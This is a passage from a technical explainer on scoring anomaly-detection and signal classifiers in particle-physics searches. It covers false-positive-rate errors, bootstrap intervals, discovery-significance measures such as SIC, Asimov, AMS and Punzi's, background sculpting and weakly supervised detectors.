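$$N = \frac{1}{f\,r^2}$$

background events.

| FPR | Background events for a 20% error | For a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
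| 0.0001 | 250,000 | 1 million |
| 0.000001 | 25 million | 100 million |

The four Dark Machines channels had about 20,000, 214,000, 340,000 and 8.5 million background events. Only the two largest had enough events to measure a false-positive rate of 0.0001 to within 20%, even before participants set aside part of the background for training.

If no background event passes, the test gives only an upper limit on the false-positive rate, f. The chance that none of N background events passes is (1 − f)^N. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on f of about 3/N at 95% confidence. No false positives among 500 events shows only that f is below about 0.6%. At that rate, up to 6,000 of the million background events in the data for A and B could pass. Showing that f is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 background events with no false positives.

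*Quantum Autoencoder on Real Hardware for New Physics Searches at Muon Colliders* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) is a recent example. An autoencoder compresses an event and reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the event is unusual. Zhang and Yang ran theirs on six qubits of a quantum computer, using 500 simulated background and 500 signal events at each of four collision energies. They reported AUCs of 0.888, 0.871, 0.928 and 0.880, without error bars.

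Hanley and McNeil's formula gives standard errors of about 0.01 for these AUCs, so the sample is large enough to show that the autoencoder separates signal from background, and does so better at the third energy than at the second. But the lowest nonzero FPR measurable with 500 events is 0.2%, and an FPR must be at least 5% to be measured to within 20% of its value. The hardware test therefore can't support any claim about an FPR of 0.1%, and Zhang and Yang don't make one. They also projected how tightly a future collider could constrain the new physics. At the energy with the highest AUC, the allowed ranges were 2.0% to 6.4% wider with the autoencoder than with conventional cuts on a few measured quantities.

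The uncertainty in the TPR also depends on the number of signal events. With 100 signal events, B's TPR of 36% at an FPR of 0.0001 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Uncertainty about the threshold adds little. If 250,000 background events determine the FPR to within 20%, the remaining error changes B's TPR by only about one percentage point, because B's curve is fairly flat there.

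A small test set can give a reasonable estimate of TPR at a fixed FPR and still be almost useless for measuring background rejection at a fixed TPR. With 100 signal events, a threshold meant to give B a TPR of 50% could easily give 45% or 55%. The measured rejection would then be about 1,700 or 340, when the true value is 741.

Researchers can sometimes make more background from existing data. Gravitational-wave astronomers shift one detector's recording relative to the other's by more than the time light takes to travel between the detectors. A real wave then no longer appears in both recordings at matching times, so any match must be a coincidence. Gupta and colleagues explain that repeating this with many different shifts can produce years of background from a much shorter recording.

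### Bootstrap intervals

A TPR at a fixed FPR has no simple error formula, because both the signal count and the threshold are uncertain. The bootstrap estimates the combined error. The grader resamples the test set's signal and background events separately, with replacement, then finds the threshold again and records the TPR. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the TPRs form an approximate 95% confidence interval. Keeping the threshold fixed would leave out its contribution to the error. To compare two classifiers, the grader scores both on each resampled set and takes the difference in TPR, so that variation they share cancels.

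Bootstrap resamples contain only events from the test set. If no background event there passes the threshold, none will pass in any resample, and the interval for the FPR will run from zero to zero. In that case, the upper limit of 3/N is the better figure to report. The interval is also unreliable when only two or three background events pass, because every resample draws its passing events from the same few.

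Resampling single events also gives intervals that are too narrow if the events are related, such as noise samples from the same noisy week. Koloniari and colleagues treated each month as one unit in their bootstrap. At one false alarm a month, the 95% interval for AresGW's average distance was 1,486 to 1,543 megaparsecs. The month used in the 2022 challenge was the best of the ten months, at 1,575 megaparsecs.

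### Choosing the threshold on the test data

A threshold chosen on the test data tends to look stricter than it is. Suppose a grader has 500 background events and sets the threshold at the highest background score. The measured FPR is zero, but on average about 0.2% of new background events would pass. This bias is serious when only a few background events pass the threshold and becomes negligible when hundreds do.

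Choosing the best of many classifiers adds a larger bias. Suppose a grader tests 20 equally good classifiers, each with a true FPR of 0.001, on 10,000 background events. They average ten false positives each, but if their errors are independent, the luckiest will typically have only four or five, so its measured FPR will be about half its true FPR.

The Dark Machines organizers could check for this because they kept a second data set secret. For each signal, they took the model's highest TPR divided by the square root of FPR across their three FPRs and all channels, then took the median over all signals. Eighteen of the selected models had a median above 2 on the first data set, but only eight of them stayed above 2 on the secret one. The normalizing flow that had the highest median on the first data set, 15, was not among the eight, while a model that combined a flow with another method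 rose from 6.3 to 19.0.

Some of this change must come from the signals, which were different in the secret data. Aarrestad and colleagues doubted that over-tuning explained the flow's fall, since nobody had tried many settings for it. They saw more signs of over-tuning in two other families of models. The leading versions of those models came from searches over 96 and 384 settings, and they also did worse on the secret data.

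The usual protection is to split the data into separate sets for training the classifier, for choosing the model and threshold, and for measuring the final rates. Zhang and Yang did this, using 10,000 events of each class to choose the model and another 10,000 for validation, then drew the hardware sample from a separate pool. At very low FPRs, such a split requires a lot of background data, because the set for choosing the threshold and the set for measuring the final FPR must each have enough background to leave about 25 events above the threshold.

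## How is a classifier's performance converted into discovery significance?

If a selection passes b background events on average, the actual number varies by about √b from one data set to the next, because counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. An excess of s signal events therefore lies about s/√b standard deviations above the expected background, and that number is its significance. Background alone would produce an excess of five standard deviations, the conventional threshold for discovery, about once in 3.5 million tries.

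With $N_s$ signal and $N_b$ background events in the data, a threshold passes TPR × $N_s$ of the first and FPR × $N_b$ of the second, so

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{b}} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\sqrt{\text{FPR}}}\times\frac{N_s}{\sqrt{N_b}}.$$

The last factor is the significance before any selection. The factor TPR/√FPR depends only on the classifier and the threshold. Gallicchio, Huth and colleagues (2010) named it the significance improvement characteristic (SIC) in *Multivariate discrimination and the Higgs+W/Z search*.

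The data for A and B contain 100 signal events and a million background events, so the starting significance is 0.1. At an FPR of 0.0001, A has a SIC of 4.3 and B has 36, which raises the significance to 0.43 for A and 3.6 for B. Selecting every event gives a SIC of 1. Because significance depends on the square root of the background, a selection that loses half the signal has to remove three-quarters of the background to leave the significance unchanged.

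Gallicchio and colleagues wanted to rank thousands of measured quantities by how much they would help find a Higgs boson produced together with a Z boson. Before using any of these quantities, they expected 370 signal and 33,700 background events at the LHC, a significance of 2.0. They argued that the quantities' relative value should hardly depend on the details of the detector simulation, although an accurate significance for the final search would have required a full one. They plotted SIC against TPR for each candidate and ranked the candidates by maximum SIC. Boosted decision trees stopped improving after the sixth or seventh variable. Their chosen variables were projected to give 10–20% more significance than those in use at the Tevatron, an older collider near Chicago. Since significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, a 20% gain is equivalent to having 44% more data.

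### Where the simple formula fails

At an FPR of one in a million, B leaves about 19 signal events and one background event. The simple formula gives a significance of 19, which is too high because the formula assumes a normal distribution, and a Poisson distribution with a small mean has a much longer upper tail. The chance that a background averaging one event produces 20 or more is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, which corresponds to only 9.0 standard deviations.

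Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues (2010) derived a better formula in *Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics*. Suppose a search observes n events. Under background alone, the probability of this count is $e^{-b}b^n/n!$. Under the best-fitting signal, the expected count is n itself, and the probability is $e^{-n}n^n/n!$. Twice the logarithm of the ratio is

$$q_0 = 2\left(n\ln\frac{n}{b} + b - n\right),$$

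and for an excess in a large enough sample, the significance is √q₀. To predict the typical significance before taking data, they replaced n by its expected value, s + b:

$$Z_A = \sqrt{2\left((s+b)\ln\left(1+\frac{s}{b}\right)-s\right)}.$$

Physicists call this the Asimov significance, after a story by Isaac Asimov in which one voter stands in for the whole electorate. It is 9.1 for 19 signal events on a background of one. When s is much smaller than b, it reduces to s/√b. In simulations by Cowan and colleagues, the likelihood method was accurate to within 10% at four standard deviations when the expected background exceeded about four events.

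The simple formula is more harmful when someone uses it to choose a threshold. B's SIC keeps rising as the threshold gets stricter, because the background's tail shrinks faster than the square of the signal's, so no threshold maximizes it. *Sensitivity of searches for new signals and its optimization* (Punzi, 2003) gives an extreme example. The formula gives a score of 32 to a selection with 0.1 expected signal events and 0.00001 expected background events, but only 10 to one with ten expected signal events and one expected background event, although a search using the first selection would probably find nothing. The Asimov formula gives 1.3 and 5.7 for the same two selections.

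### AMS and Punzi's measure

The 2014 Higgs challenge graded its entries by the approximate median significance, or AMS, which is the Asimov formula with a constant added to the background:

$$\text{AMS} = \sqrt{2\left((s+b+b_r)\ln\left(1+\frac{s}{b+b_r}\right)-s\right)}, \qquad b_r = 10.$$

The constant makes the score behave as if at least ten background events always passed, which reduces its variance, as *On the impact of selected modern deep-learning techniques* (2020) explains. Without it, a contestant could win by finding a threshold that a few background events happened to miss. But the constant also makes AMS undervalue selections with very little background. Elwood, Krücker and Shchedrolosiev (2020) point out in *Direct optimization of the discovery significance in machine learning* that it would prevent them from finding a region free of background.

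The constant does not remove all the noise. *Evolutionary algorithms for hyperparameter optimization in machine learning* (2020) reports a sizable difference between AMS on the training and test samples and adds a penalty for it. AMS is still used, including in rewards for AI agents. *Sample-Size Scalability and Representation Sensitivity of Quantum Machine Learning Models* (2026) keeps the constant at 10, chooses each threshold on validation data and reports AMS on test data. Its test samples hold only 800 events, weighted to represent a much larger set, so a few background events could change a score considerably.

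AMS and the Asimov formula both require a value for s, which nobody knows for a hypothetical particle. Punzi avoided this requirement by asking how strong a signal must be for the search to either discover it or rule it out.

For example, at an FPR of one in a million, B selects one background event on average, and ten selected events are enough for five standard deviations. To have a 95% chance of selecting at least ten, the search needs an average of about 14.7 selected signal events, which means about 77 signal events in the data before selection. If fewer than ten events are selected, the search can exclude a signal that strong at 95% confidence. With A, the search needs about 1,600 signal events at an FPR of 0.001, which is close to A's best threshold. B can therefore detect a signal about 20 times rarer.

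Punzi's approximate formula for choosing the threshold is to maximize

$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{a/2+\sqrt{b}},$$

where a is the number of standard deviations required for a discovery. The signal's rate does not appear, and the a/2 stops the measure from growing without limit when the background vanishes. (This short form demands the same number of standard deviations for the chance of missing the signal. A longer version lets the two differ.) Punzi (2020) later extended the method to searches that combine several channels, in *Sensitivity optimization of multichannel searches for new signals*.

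The measures disagree about how strict B's threshold should be:

| FPR | Signal | Background | s/√b | Asimov | AMS | Punzi (a = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 48 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.014 |
| 0.0001 | 36 | 100 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.029 |
| 0.00001 | 26 | 10 | 8.3 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 0.047 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 1 | 19 | 9.1 | 4.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.0000001 | 14 | 0.1 | 43 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 0.048 |

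The Asimov formula and AMS stay close to s/√b while the background is large. Punzi's measure is on a different scale, so it can be compared with the others only by where it peaks. Among the thresholds in the table, AMS is highest at the one with ten background events, and Punzi's measure is highest at the one with a single background event.

### Why the peak of a SIC curve is noisy

At strict thresholds, the measured FPR depends on only a handful of background events, and SIC divides by the square root of the FPR. If one event passes where four would pass on average, the measured SIC is twice the true value. Taking the maximum of the SIC curve makes this worse, because the maximum tends to fall at a threshold where, by chance, too few background events passed.

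A's true maximum SIC is 4.4, at an FPR of about 0.0004. If a grader measures it with 10,000 background events, the highest background score will be below 3.5 in about one test set in ten. A threshold just under that score passes one background event and at least 6.7% of the signal, so the measured SIC is at least 6.7. If no background event passes, the measured SIC is infinite.

The usual remedy is to ignore the part of the curve with too few background events. *Back To The Roots* (2023) and *Residual ANODE* (2023), two papers on anomaly detection, cut the curve off where the statistical error on the FPR exceeds 20%, which happens when fewer than 25 background events pass. At that cutoff, the error on SIC is about half as large, or 10%.

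Athanasakos, Grieninger and colleagues (2026) are stricter and require at least 100 background events to pass the threshold. In *Full-event anomaly detection for new physics searches at the Electron-Ion Collider*, they simulated a search for a new boson at a planned American collider. When they allowed any threshold that at least one background event passed, the maximum SIC averaged 41 over three training runs. When they required at least 100, the maximum SIC of the same classifiers averaged 17 and varied much less between runs.

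Some of that drop may be real, because a classifier can truly have a higher SIC at stricter thresholds. With a million background events in the test set, B's maximum would be about 36 under the 100-event rule and about 60 under the 20% rule. With ten million, the 100-event rule would give about 83. A maximum SIC is therefore comparable only between classifiers tested with the same rule on equally large background samples. *Residual ANODE* also reports SIC at a fixed FPR of 0.001, where A has 4.4 and B has 15. (All of these figures need labeled events, so on real data a searcher can only estimate SIC indirectly.)

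The noise is also an argument for AUC. *Study of enhancing the signal-background separation for the Higgs boson production* (2026) compares many network designs by AUC, on the grounds that the maximum significance rests on only a fraction of the events. That is reasonable for a first screening of similar designs, but it reduces noise at the risk of bias. AUC would still wrongly rank A above B, however many events the test set contained. SIC at a moderately strict FPR, with a few hundred background events passing, would be nearly as stable and would rank them correctly.

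### When the background is uncertain

So far b has been known exactly. In a real search, physicists estimate it from simulation or from a control region, a part of the data with little or no signal. If the estimate has an error of $\sigma_b$, independent of the counting noise, the two variances add, and the significance is about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{b+\sigma_b^2}}.$$

For B at an FPR of 0.0001, a 10% error on the 100 background events adds a variance of 100 to the existing 100, which lowers the significance from 3.6 to 2.5. An error of this size can easily arise, because a control region as large as the signal region will also contain about 100 background events, give or take ten.

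*Discovery Sensitivity for a Counting Experiment with Background Uncertainty* (2026) treats the counts in the signal and control regions as two measurements and replaces both by their expected values. The resulting Asimov formula is

$$Z_A=\sqrt{2\left((s+b)\ln\frac{(s+b)(b+\sigma_b^2)}{b^2+(s+b)\sigma_b^2}-\frac{b^2}{\sigma_b^2}\ln\left(1+\frac{\sigma_b^2 s}{b(b+\sigma_b^2)}\right)\right)}.$$

For B it gives 2.3.

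More data reduces the counting noise relative to the signal, but it may not reduce the relative error on the background, for instance if the simulation is flawed. If that error stays at a fraction r of b, the significance cannot exceed (s/b)/r. With a hundred times as much data, B would reach 36 standard deviations at an FPR of 0.0001 if the background were known exactly, but only 3.6 with a 10% error. At an FPR of 0.001, where precision is below 5%, the same error would reduce the significance from 15 to 0.5. Precision therefore matters for discovery when the background is uncertain, and the best threshold is stricter than the one that maximizes SIC.

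For the Higgs search studied by Gallicchio and colleagues, earlier work had proposed keeping only events in which the Z boson has high momentum perpendicular to the beam. This cut reduces the signal by a factor of 20 and the background by a factor of 320. Its SIC is 0.89, a slight loss of significance by this measure, but it makes the ratio of signal to background 16 times higher. If the same factors applied to the 370 signal and 33,700 background events, a background error of 1% would reduce the significance without the cut from 2.0 to about 1.0. With the cut, the significance would stay at 1.8.

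### Background sculpting

In many searches, physicists look for a bump, a narrow excess of events near one mass on top of a smooth background. They fit a curve to the sidebands, the mass ranges on either side of the suspected bump, and use it to predict the background in between. The CMS Collaboration (2025), which runs one of the LHC's large detectors, explains in *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* that this method works only if the selection leaves the shape of the mass spectrum nearly unchanged. Physicists say that a selection that distorts this shape sculpts the background.

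Suppose a classifier passes 1% of the background at most masses but 1.3% in the window under study. If the background estimate from the sidebands is 100 events, about 130 will appear in the window even with no signal, an apparent excess of three standard deviations. Neither AUC nor SIC reveals this problem, since both can be high for a classifier that has partly learned to recognize the mass.

Benne, Hein and colleagues (2026) measured and reduced sculpting in *Domain Adaptation against Background Sculpting in Anomaly Detection at the LHC*. Their tests used a million simulated background events, each with two jets. They divided the mass spectrum into 300 bins with equal numbers of events, applied a selection, and compared the number left in each bin with what a random selection would leave. If each bin starts with n events, the selection keeps a fraction ε overall, and $N_i$ events remain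 in bin i, their measure amounts to

$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{300}\frac{(N_i-\varepsilon n)^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,n}.$$

Dividing the sum by the number of degrees of freedom gives a value near 1 if the changes are no larger than chance, and a higher value if the selection distorts the distribution. When ε is 1%, each bin should keep about 33 events, give or take six. A bin with 50 would add about 8 to the sum.

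The classifiers used weak supervision, which trains a network to tell two mixed samples apart without labels for individual events. One sample was the data in the mass window, and the other was meant to represent the background there. With four input variables that hardly depend on mass, an idealized version of the method sculpted the mass distribution only slightly. Adding the angular distance between the jets, which depends strongly on mass, raised the measure of sculpting more than tenfold, and several of the ten runs produced clear bumps or dips.

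The remedy, domain adaptation, adds a second output to the network. The first output separates the two samples, and the second predicts whether a sideband event came from below or above the window. Both outputs use the same early layers. Training adjusts the second output to make its predictions more accurate, but adjusts the early layers to make them less accurate, so the early layers lose information about mass. For the idealized method, this brought the measure close to 1 with almost no loss in maximum SIC, which was about 16 for strong signals.

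The remedy was less reliable in a harder case. One method, CWoLa Hunting, trains a network to tell the window from narrow sidebands next to it. With the angular distance included, the network could tell them apart by mass alone, so it created a false peak and had almost no ability to find signal. Training the second output to guess the sideband did not fix either problem at any weighting the team tried. Training it to predict the mass itself removed the false peak in five of ten runs.

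The second task also needs a weight, and if the weight is too large, some runs lose the signal entirely. Benne and colleagues chose it partly by checking sensitivity to a known simulated signal, which is impossible when searching for something unknown. They also did not fit the sidebands after selection, so it is unclear how the remaining distortion would affect a claimed significance.

A simpler approach is to let the threshold vary with mass. Athanasakos and colleagues converted each score into a percentile among background events of similar mass, so selecting the top 1% keeps 1% of the background at every mass. This requires an accurate background model and enough background events at each mass to measure the percentiles.

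### The look-elsewhere effect

A search for a particle of unknown mass tests many masses, and each test is another chance for background to produce an excess. In a single mass window, background alone would reach 3.6 standard deviations about once in 6,300 tries. If the search covers 50 independent windows, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 0.8%, which corresponds to only 2.4 standard deviations. Physicists call 3.6 the local significance and 2.4 the global significance. Athanasakos and colleagues report local significances because they assumed a known mass window. The correction leaves the order of two classifiers unchanged if both searches cover the same windows. Trying many classifiers or thresholds on the real data and reporting the largest excess would require a similar correction.

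### Using all the scores

A single threshold treats an event just above it the same as the most signal-like event in the data. Suppose one range of scores contains ten signal and ten background events, and a lower range contains ten signal and 100 background events. A threshold that includes both ranges gives a significance of 20/√110, or 1.9. Keeping only the upper range gives 10/√10, or 3.2, so mixing in the lower range lowers the significance. Counting the ranges separately and adding their significances in quadrature gives √(3.2² + 1²), or 3.3, which is slightly higher than the upper range gives alone.

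Physicists therefore often fit the whole histogram of scores. Valassi proposed a matching measure for experiments that estimate a signal's rate. It is based on Fisher information, which is 1 divided by the square of the statistical error on the measured quantity. A bin with s signal and b background events contributes information proportional to s²/(s + b), and the contributions of separate bins add up. Dividing the total by what a perfect classifier would give produces a number between 0 and 1:

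$$\text{FIP}_2=\int_0^1\frac{d(\text{TPR})}{1+\dfrac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\dfrac{d(\text{FPR})}{d(\text{TPR})}}.$$

Each bin of scores corresponds to a short stretch of the ROC curve. The slope of that stretch and the prevalence π determine the precision within the bin, and the integral averages this precision over all signal events. For a single threshold, the corresponding measure is TPR times precision.

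| | Best single threshold | Fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0019 | 0.0048 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.23 |

With $N_s$ signal events in the data, the relative error on the measured rate is 1 divided by the square root of the product of this number and $N_s$. For B, the fit lowers the error from 22% to 21%. A gains much more in relative terms, because its signal is spread over a wide range of scores with low but varying precision. In a discovery search, combining the Asimov significances of narrow bins in quadrature would raise A's significance from 0.44 at its best threshold to about 0.72, still far below B's.

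Unlike AUC, Valassi's measure uses the prevalence and gives no credit for rejecting background that was easy to reject. If one concave ROC curve lies above another everywhere, it also scores higher on this measure. But the formula needs a smooth curve. A finite test set produces a staircase, and the formula treats every vertical step as a region of pure signal, so the result is too high. Valassi therefore replaces the staircase with its convex hull, the tightest concave curve that lies on or above it, before applying the formula.

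Cota Rodríguez, Corral and Murillo Quijada (2026) used a fit of this kind in *Impact of neutral fluxes and signal significance optimization*. They simulated two rare ways of making pairs of top quarks in which one of the colliding protons survives. That proton emits a photon in one process and, in the other, a pomeron, which is a strongly interacting object with no net color charge. They trained networks to maximize AUC, then fitted histograms of the networks' scores.

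| Process | AUC against the main background | Expected significance |
|---|---|---|
| Photon | 0.992 | 5.0 |
| Pomeron | 0.879 | 12.1 |

The process with the much lower AUC has the higher expected significance, mainly because it happens about nine times as often. AUC contains no information about rates, so it cannot show which of two signals an experiment will find first. The fit accounted for the limited size of the simulated samples but not for other errors in the background's size or shape, so the significances in a real experiment would probably be lower.

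### Training on significance directly

Standard training methods cannot maximize significance in its usual form, because it depends on all the selected events together and jumps when an event crosses the threshold. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy instead, which penalizes wrong probabilities for each event separately. The review *Boosted decision trees* (2022) says that AUC is rarely the number physicists want to optimize, but that running a full analysis at each training step usually takes too much computation.

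Elwood and colleagues made the counts smooth by adding up the network's outputs, so that an event with an output of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a selected event. The loss was 1 divided by the Asimov significance, which included an assumed error on the background. They tested this on a simulated search for heavy partners of the top quark, with either a large or small mass gap between the new particles. In both versions, they used the threshold with the highest Asimov significance.

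| Mass gap | Background error | Significance, cross-entropy | Significance, Asimov loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10% | 4.5 ± 0.3 | 3.6 ± 0.2 |
| Large | 30% | 4.0 ± 0.3 | 4.0 ± 0.5 |
| Large | 50% | 3.5 ± 0.3 | 4.2 ± 0.7 |
| Small | 10% | 10.7 ± 0.3 | 10.8 ± 0.3 |
| Small | 30% | 6.8 ± 0.3 | 6.8 ± 0.4 |
| Small | 50% | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 6.2 ± 0.6 |

The new loss clearly helped in only one case and clearly did harm in another. Where it helped, it selected 12 signal events on a background of 0.5, compared with 41 on a background of 7. Elwood and colleagues wanted more study of counts this low.

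Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) built a loss from s/√b in *Loss function to optimise signal significance in particle physics*. They tested it on a linear classifier with two input variables and two kinds of background, one a hundred times as common as the other. The new loss moved the decision boundary to remove more of the common background, and moved it again when they swapped the two rates. Its highest significance was similar to that from cross-entropy, but at a higher TPR.

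The gain is modest. At equal s/√b, a selection that keeps more signal also keeps more background, so an error in the background estimate would hurt it more. The comparison was also uneven, because the cross-entropy version treated all events equally and had no information about the rates. Weighting the background events by rate would have supplied that information. Bardhan and colleagues acknowledge this option but say finding the best weights takes trial and error. They also say the loss still needs testing on deep networks and realistic signals.

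Theory gives a reason to expect small gains. At a fixed FPR, a higher TPR raises s/√b, the Asimov significance, AMS and Punzi's measure. The likelihood ratio gives the highest TPR at every FPR, so it is the best score for all four measures, and only the best threshold differs between them. Kotłowski (2014) proved a version of this for imperfect classifiers in *Consistent optimization of AMS by logistic loss minimization*. Many entrants in the Higgs challenge had trained with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, then tuned the threshold for AMS on separate data. Kotłowski showed that with this method, as the classifier's ordinary loss approaches its best possible value, the squared AMS does too.

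A special loss can still help a model that is too simple to learn the likelihood ratio everywhere, because it steers the model toward the region that matters. Both tests used such a model, one a linear classifier and the other a network with a single hidden layer of 23 neurons. Other direct methods include *Weighted Classification Cascades for Optimizing Discovery Significance in the HiggsML Challenge* (2014), which improves AMS by solving a series of weighted classification problems, and *Punzi-loss* (2021), which trains on a smooth version of Punzi's measure.

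*Machine-Learning-Inspired SMEFT Simplified Template Cross Sections* (2026), a study of Higgs bosons produced with Z bosons, describes training a linear boundary for ordinary classification, then adjusting its slope and position to maximize the Asimov significance with a background error of 30% or 50%. The best boundary had nearly the same orientation as the original.

Direct training can help more when the classifier affects how well physicists can estimate the background, because tuning a threshold cannot fix that. One common method gives each event two scores and divides the data into four regions, according to whether each score is high or low. If the scores are independent for background events, the counts in three regions predict the background in the fourth, where both scores are high. *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation* (2025), from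 CMS, tested a loss that penalizes both dependence between the scores and errors in the predicted background. Of the three versions compared, this combined loss had the smallest average prediction error and the highest significance. Penalizing only the prediction error sometimes gave a similar significance, but with larger average errors.

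## How can a detector be scored when the signal is unknown?

Calculating AUC, AUPRC or SIC requires labeled events, but in a real search for something new, nobody knows which events are signal. In *Classifying Anomalies THrough Outer Density Estimation (CATHODE)*, Hallin, Isaacson and colleagues (2021) compared detectors by their ROC and SIC curves on simulated collisions, but pointed out that physicists could not draw either curve in an actual experiment.

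Physicists usually score a detector on a benchmark signal. They simulate a hypothetical particle, mix its events into background, and measure how well the detector finds them. The score can be very different for another particle. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) describes a CMS search that tried its detectors on about 20 benchmark signals. The best detector raised the significance of some signals up to sixfold compared with a search that didn't use a detector to select events, but no detector helped with several harder ones. Adding more benchmarks cannot fully solve this problem, because statisticians have proved that no test is sensitive to every possible departure from the background.

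Benchmarks also influence the design of the detector. In the CMS search, one method scored the two jets in each event separately. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* reports that the team combined the scores by taking the larger of the two percentiles, because this worked most reliably across the benchmark signals. The choice was sensible, but the detector may do worse on signals unlike those benchmarks. Amram and colleagues suggest testing the finished detector on signals its developers have never seen, ideally chosen by outsiders.

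Researchers can also test a detector on a known particle. CMS used its methods to pick out pairs of top quarks in real data. These pairs made up less than 1% of the events before selection and most of them afterward. But top-quark pairs do not form a narrow mass peak, so the team had to change both the training and the final analysis.

### Weak supervision

Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, showed that a classifier can learn to separate signal from background without labeled events. The classifier learns to tell which of two samples an event came from. The samples must contain different fractions of signal, but the fractions need not be known.

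This works because the two tasks have the same ideal ranking. Suppose a fraction f of one sample is signal and the other sample is pure background. If an event has a signal-to-background likelihood ratio of L, its likelihood ratio between the two samples is

$$fL + (1-f),$$

which rises whenever L rises. In the earlier photon example, the values of L were 50, 3.3 and 0.22. With a signal fraction of 1%, the ratios between the samples would be 1.49, 1.02 and 0.99. They are much closer together but in the same order. If both samples contain signal, with fractions $f_1$ and $f_2$, the ratio becomes

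$$\frac{f_1L+(1-f_1)}{f_2L+(1-f_2)},$$

which still rises with L as long as $f_1$ is larger than $f_2$.

In a search for a particle of unknown mass, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a window of masses where the particle might be.
2. Build a background template, a sample that imitates the background inside the window.
3. Train a classifier to tell events in the window from events in the template.
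4. Apply it to events that it did not train on, and keep the highest-scoring ones, for example the top 1%.
5. Look for a bump in the mass spectrum of the events that remain, then repeat the procedure for other windows.

CMS used twelve overlapping windows. It split the data into five parts and scored each part with classifiers trained only on the other four.

CWoLa Hunting uses the sidebands next to the window as its template. CATHODE, which Hallin and colleagues introduced, learns how the background's features vary with mass outside the window, extends that pattern into the window, and generates artificial background events there. On a simulated data set with 1,000 signal events, CATHODE reached a maximum SIC of 14, compared with 11 for CWoLa Hunting. When the team made two of the features depend on mass, CATHODE still reached about 10, but CWoLa Hunting could no longer find the signal.

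Metodiev and colleagues' proof assumes that the background in the template exactly matches that in the window. When signal is rare, a small mismatch can separate the samples better than the signal does. The classifier then learns the mismatch instead of the signal, as CWoLa Hunting did here.

The proof also describes an ideal classifier with unlimited data. In practice, a weakly supervised detector's performance depends on how much signal is in its training data, and if there is none, it can only learn noise. A benchmark result is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector used in an experiment will perform, because training on the real data produces a different detector.

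### How much AUC can a mixed sample show?

A searcher can still calculate the AUC between the window and the template, treating every event in the window as if it were signal. To see what this measures, draw one event at random from each sample. With probability f, the window event is signal and outscores the background event with probability AUC. Otherwise both events are background, and each is equally likely to have the higher score. So

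$$\text{AUC}_{\text{mixed}} = f\,\text{AUC} + \frac{1-f}{2} = \frac12 + f\left(\text{AUC}-\frac12\right).$$

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) derives a general version for two mixed samples, in which the difference between their signal fractions replaces f.

The data that Hallin and colleagues used had 772 signal events among the 122,124 in the window, the same counts as in the data that Diefenbacher and colleagues later gave to AI agents. Because only 0.63% of these events are signal, even a perfect detector would have a mixed AUC of just 0.503. With a template of the same size, random scores would give 0.500 with a standard error of 0.0012. A perfect detector would therefore be 2.7 standard errors above chance, and a detector with a true AUC of 0.9 would be 2.2 above, so it would be hard to tell the two apart by mixed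 AUC.

Athanasakos and colleagues also note that, in their simulated search, a mixed AUC can be close to 0.5 even if the classifier separates signal from background well. At a signal fraction of 0.4%, their classifier's true AUC of about 0.9 corresponds to a mixed AUC of 0.5016.

The ceiling is higher when the signal fraction is large. The CYGNO experiment looks for dark matter by photographing faint light from particle tracks in a gas. Neutrons knock into atomic nuclei as dark-matter particles would, so the team can practice with a neutron source. In *Trigger Optimization and Event Classification for Dark Matter Searches*, Amaro, Antonietti and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell images taken with the source from images taken without it. By comparing event rates, they estimated that the source caused 32.0 ± 0.9% of the events in the images taken with it. The highest possible mixed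 AUC was therefore 0.5 + 0.32/2, or 0.660 ± 0.005.

With this ceiling, a measured AUC of 0.63 would correspond to a true AUC of about 0.91, so a low score does not necessarily mean the classifier is poor. Amaro and colleagues report that their classifier approaches the ceiling, but they do not give its AUC. The source also produces gamma rays, which hit electrons instead of nuclei. A high AUC would therefore show that the classifier recognizes events caused by the source, but not necessarily the nuclear recoils that matter for dark matter. The highest-scoring images contained compact, round spots, as nuclear recoils should, but the team has left a quantitative check with labeled simulations for later.

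In a search for a new particle, f is unknown, so nobody can convert a mixed AUC into a true one. Ranking detectors does not require the conversion, because with a perfect template and enough data, the detector with the higher mixed AUC also has the higher true AUC. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves a similar result for data in which only some of the positives have labels. But ranking by true AUC can still favor the wrong detector when signals are rare. It does so for A and B, whose mixed AUCs would be 0.500042 and 0.500041, a difference far too small to measure with a standard error of about 0.0004.

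### The ARGOS measure

Hein, Kasieczka and colleagues (2025), in *How to pick the best anomaly detector?*, proposed a measure that estimates SIC instead of AUC from unlabeled data. They call it ARGOS, short for "Above Random Gain Of SIC". At a given threshold, let $\varepsilon_{\text{window}}$ be the fraction of window events that the detector selects and $\varepsilon_{\text{template}}$ the fraction of template events. Then

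$$\text{ARGOS} = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{window}}}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{template}}}} - \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{template}}}.$$

If the template is perfect, $\varepsilon_{\text{template}}$ is the FPR. The window contains a fraction f of signal, so $\varepsilon_{\text{window}}$ is f × TPR + (1 − f) × FPR. Substituting both gives

$$\text{ARGOS} = \frac{f\,\text{TPR}+(1-f)\,\text{FPR}}{\sqrt{\text{FPR}}}-\sqrt{\text{FPR}} = f\left(\text{SIC}-\sqrt{\text{FPR}}\right).$$

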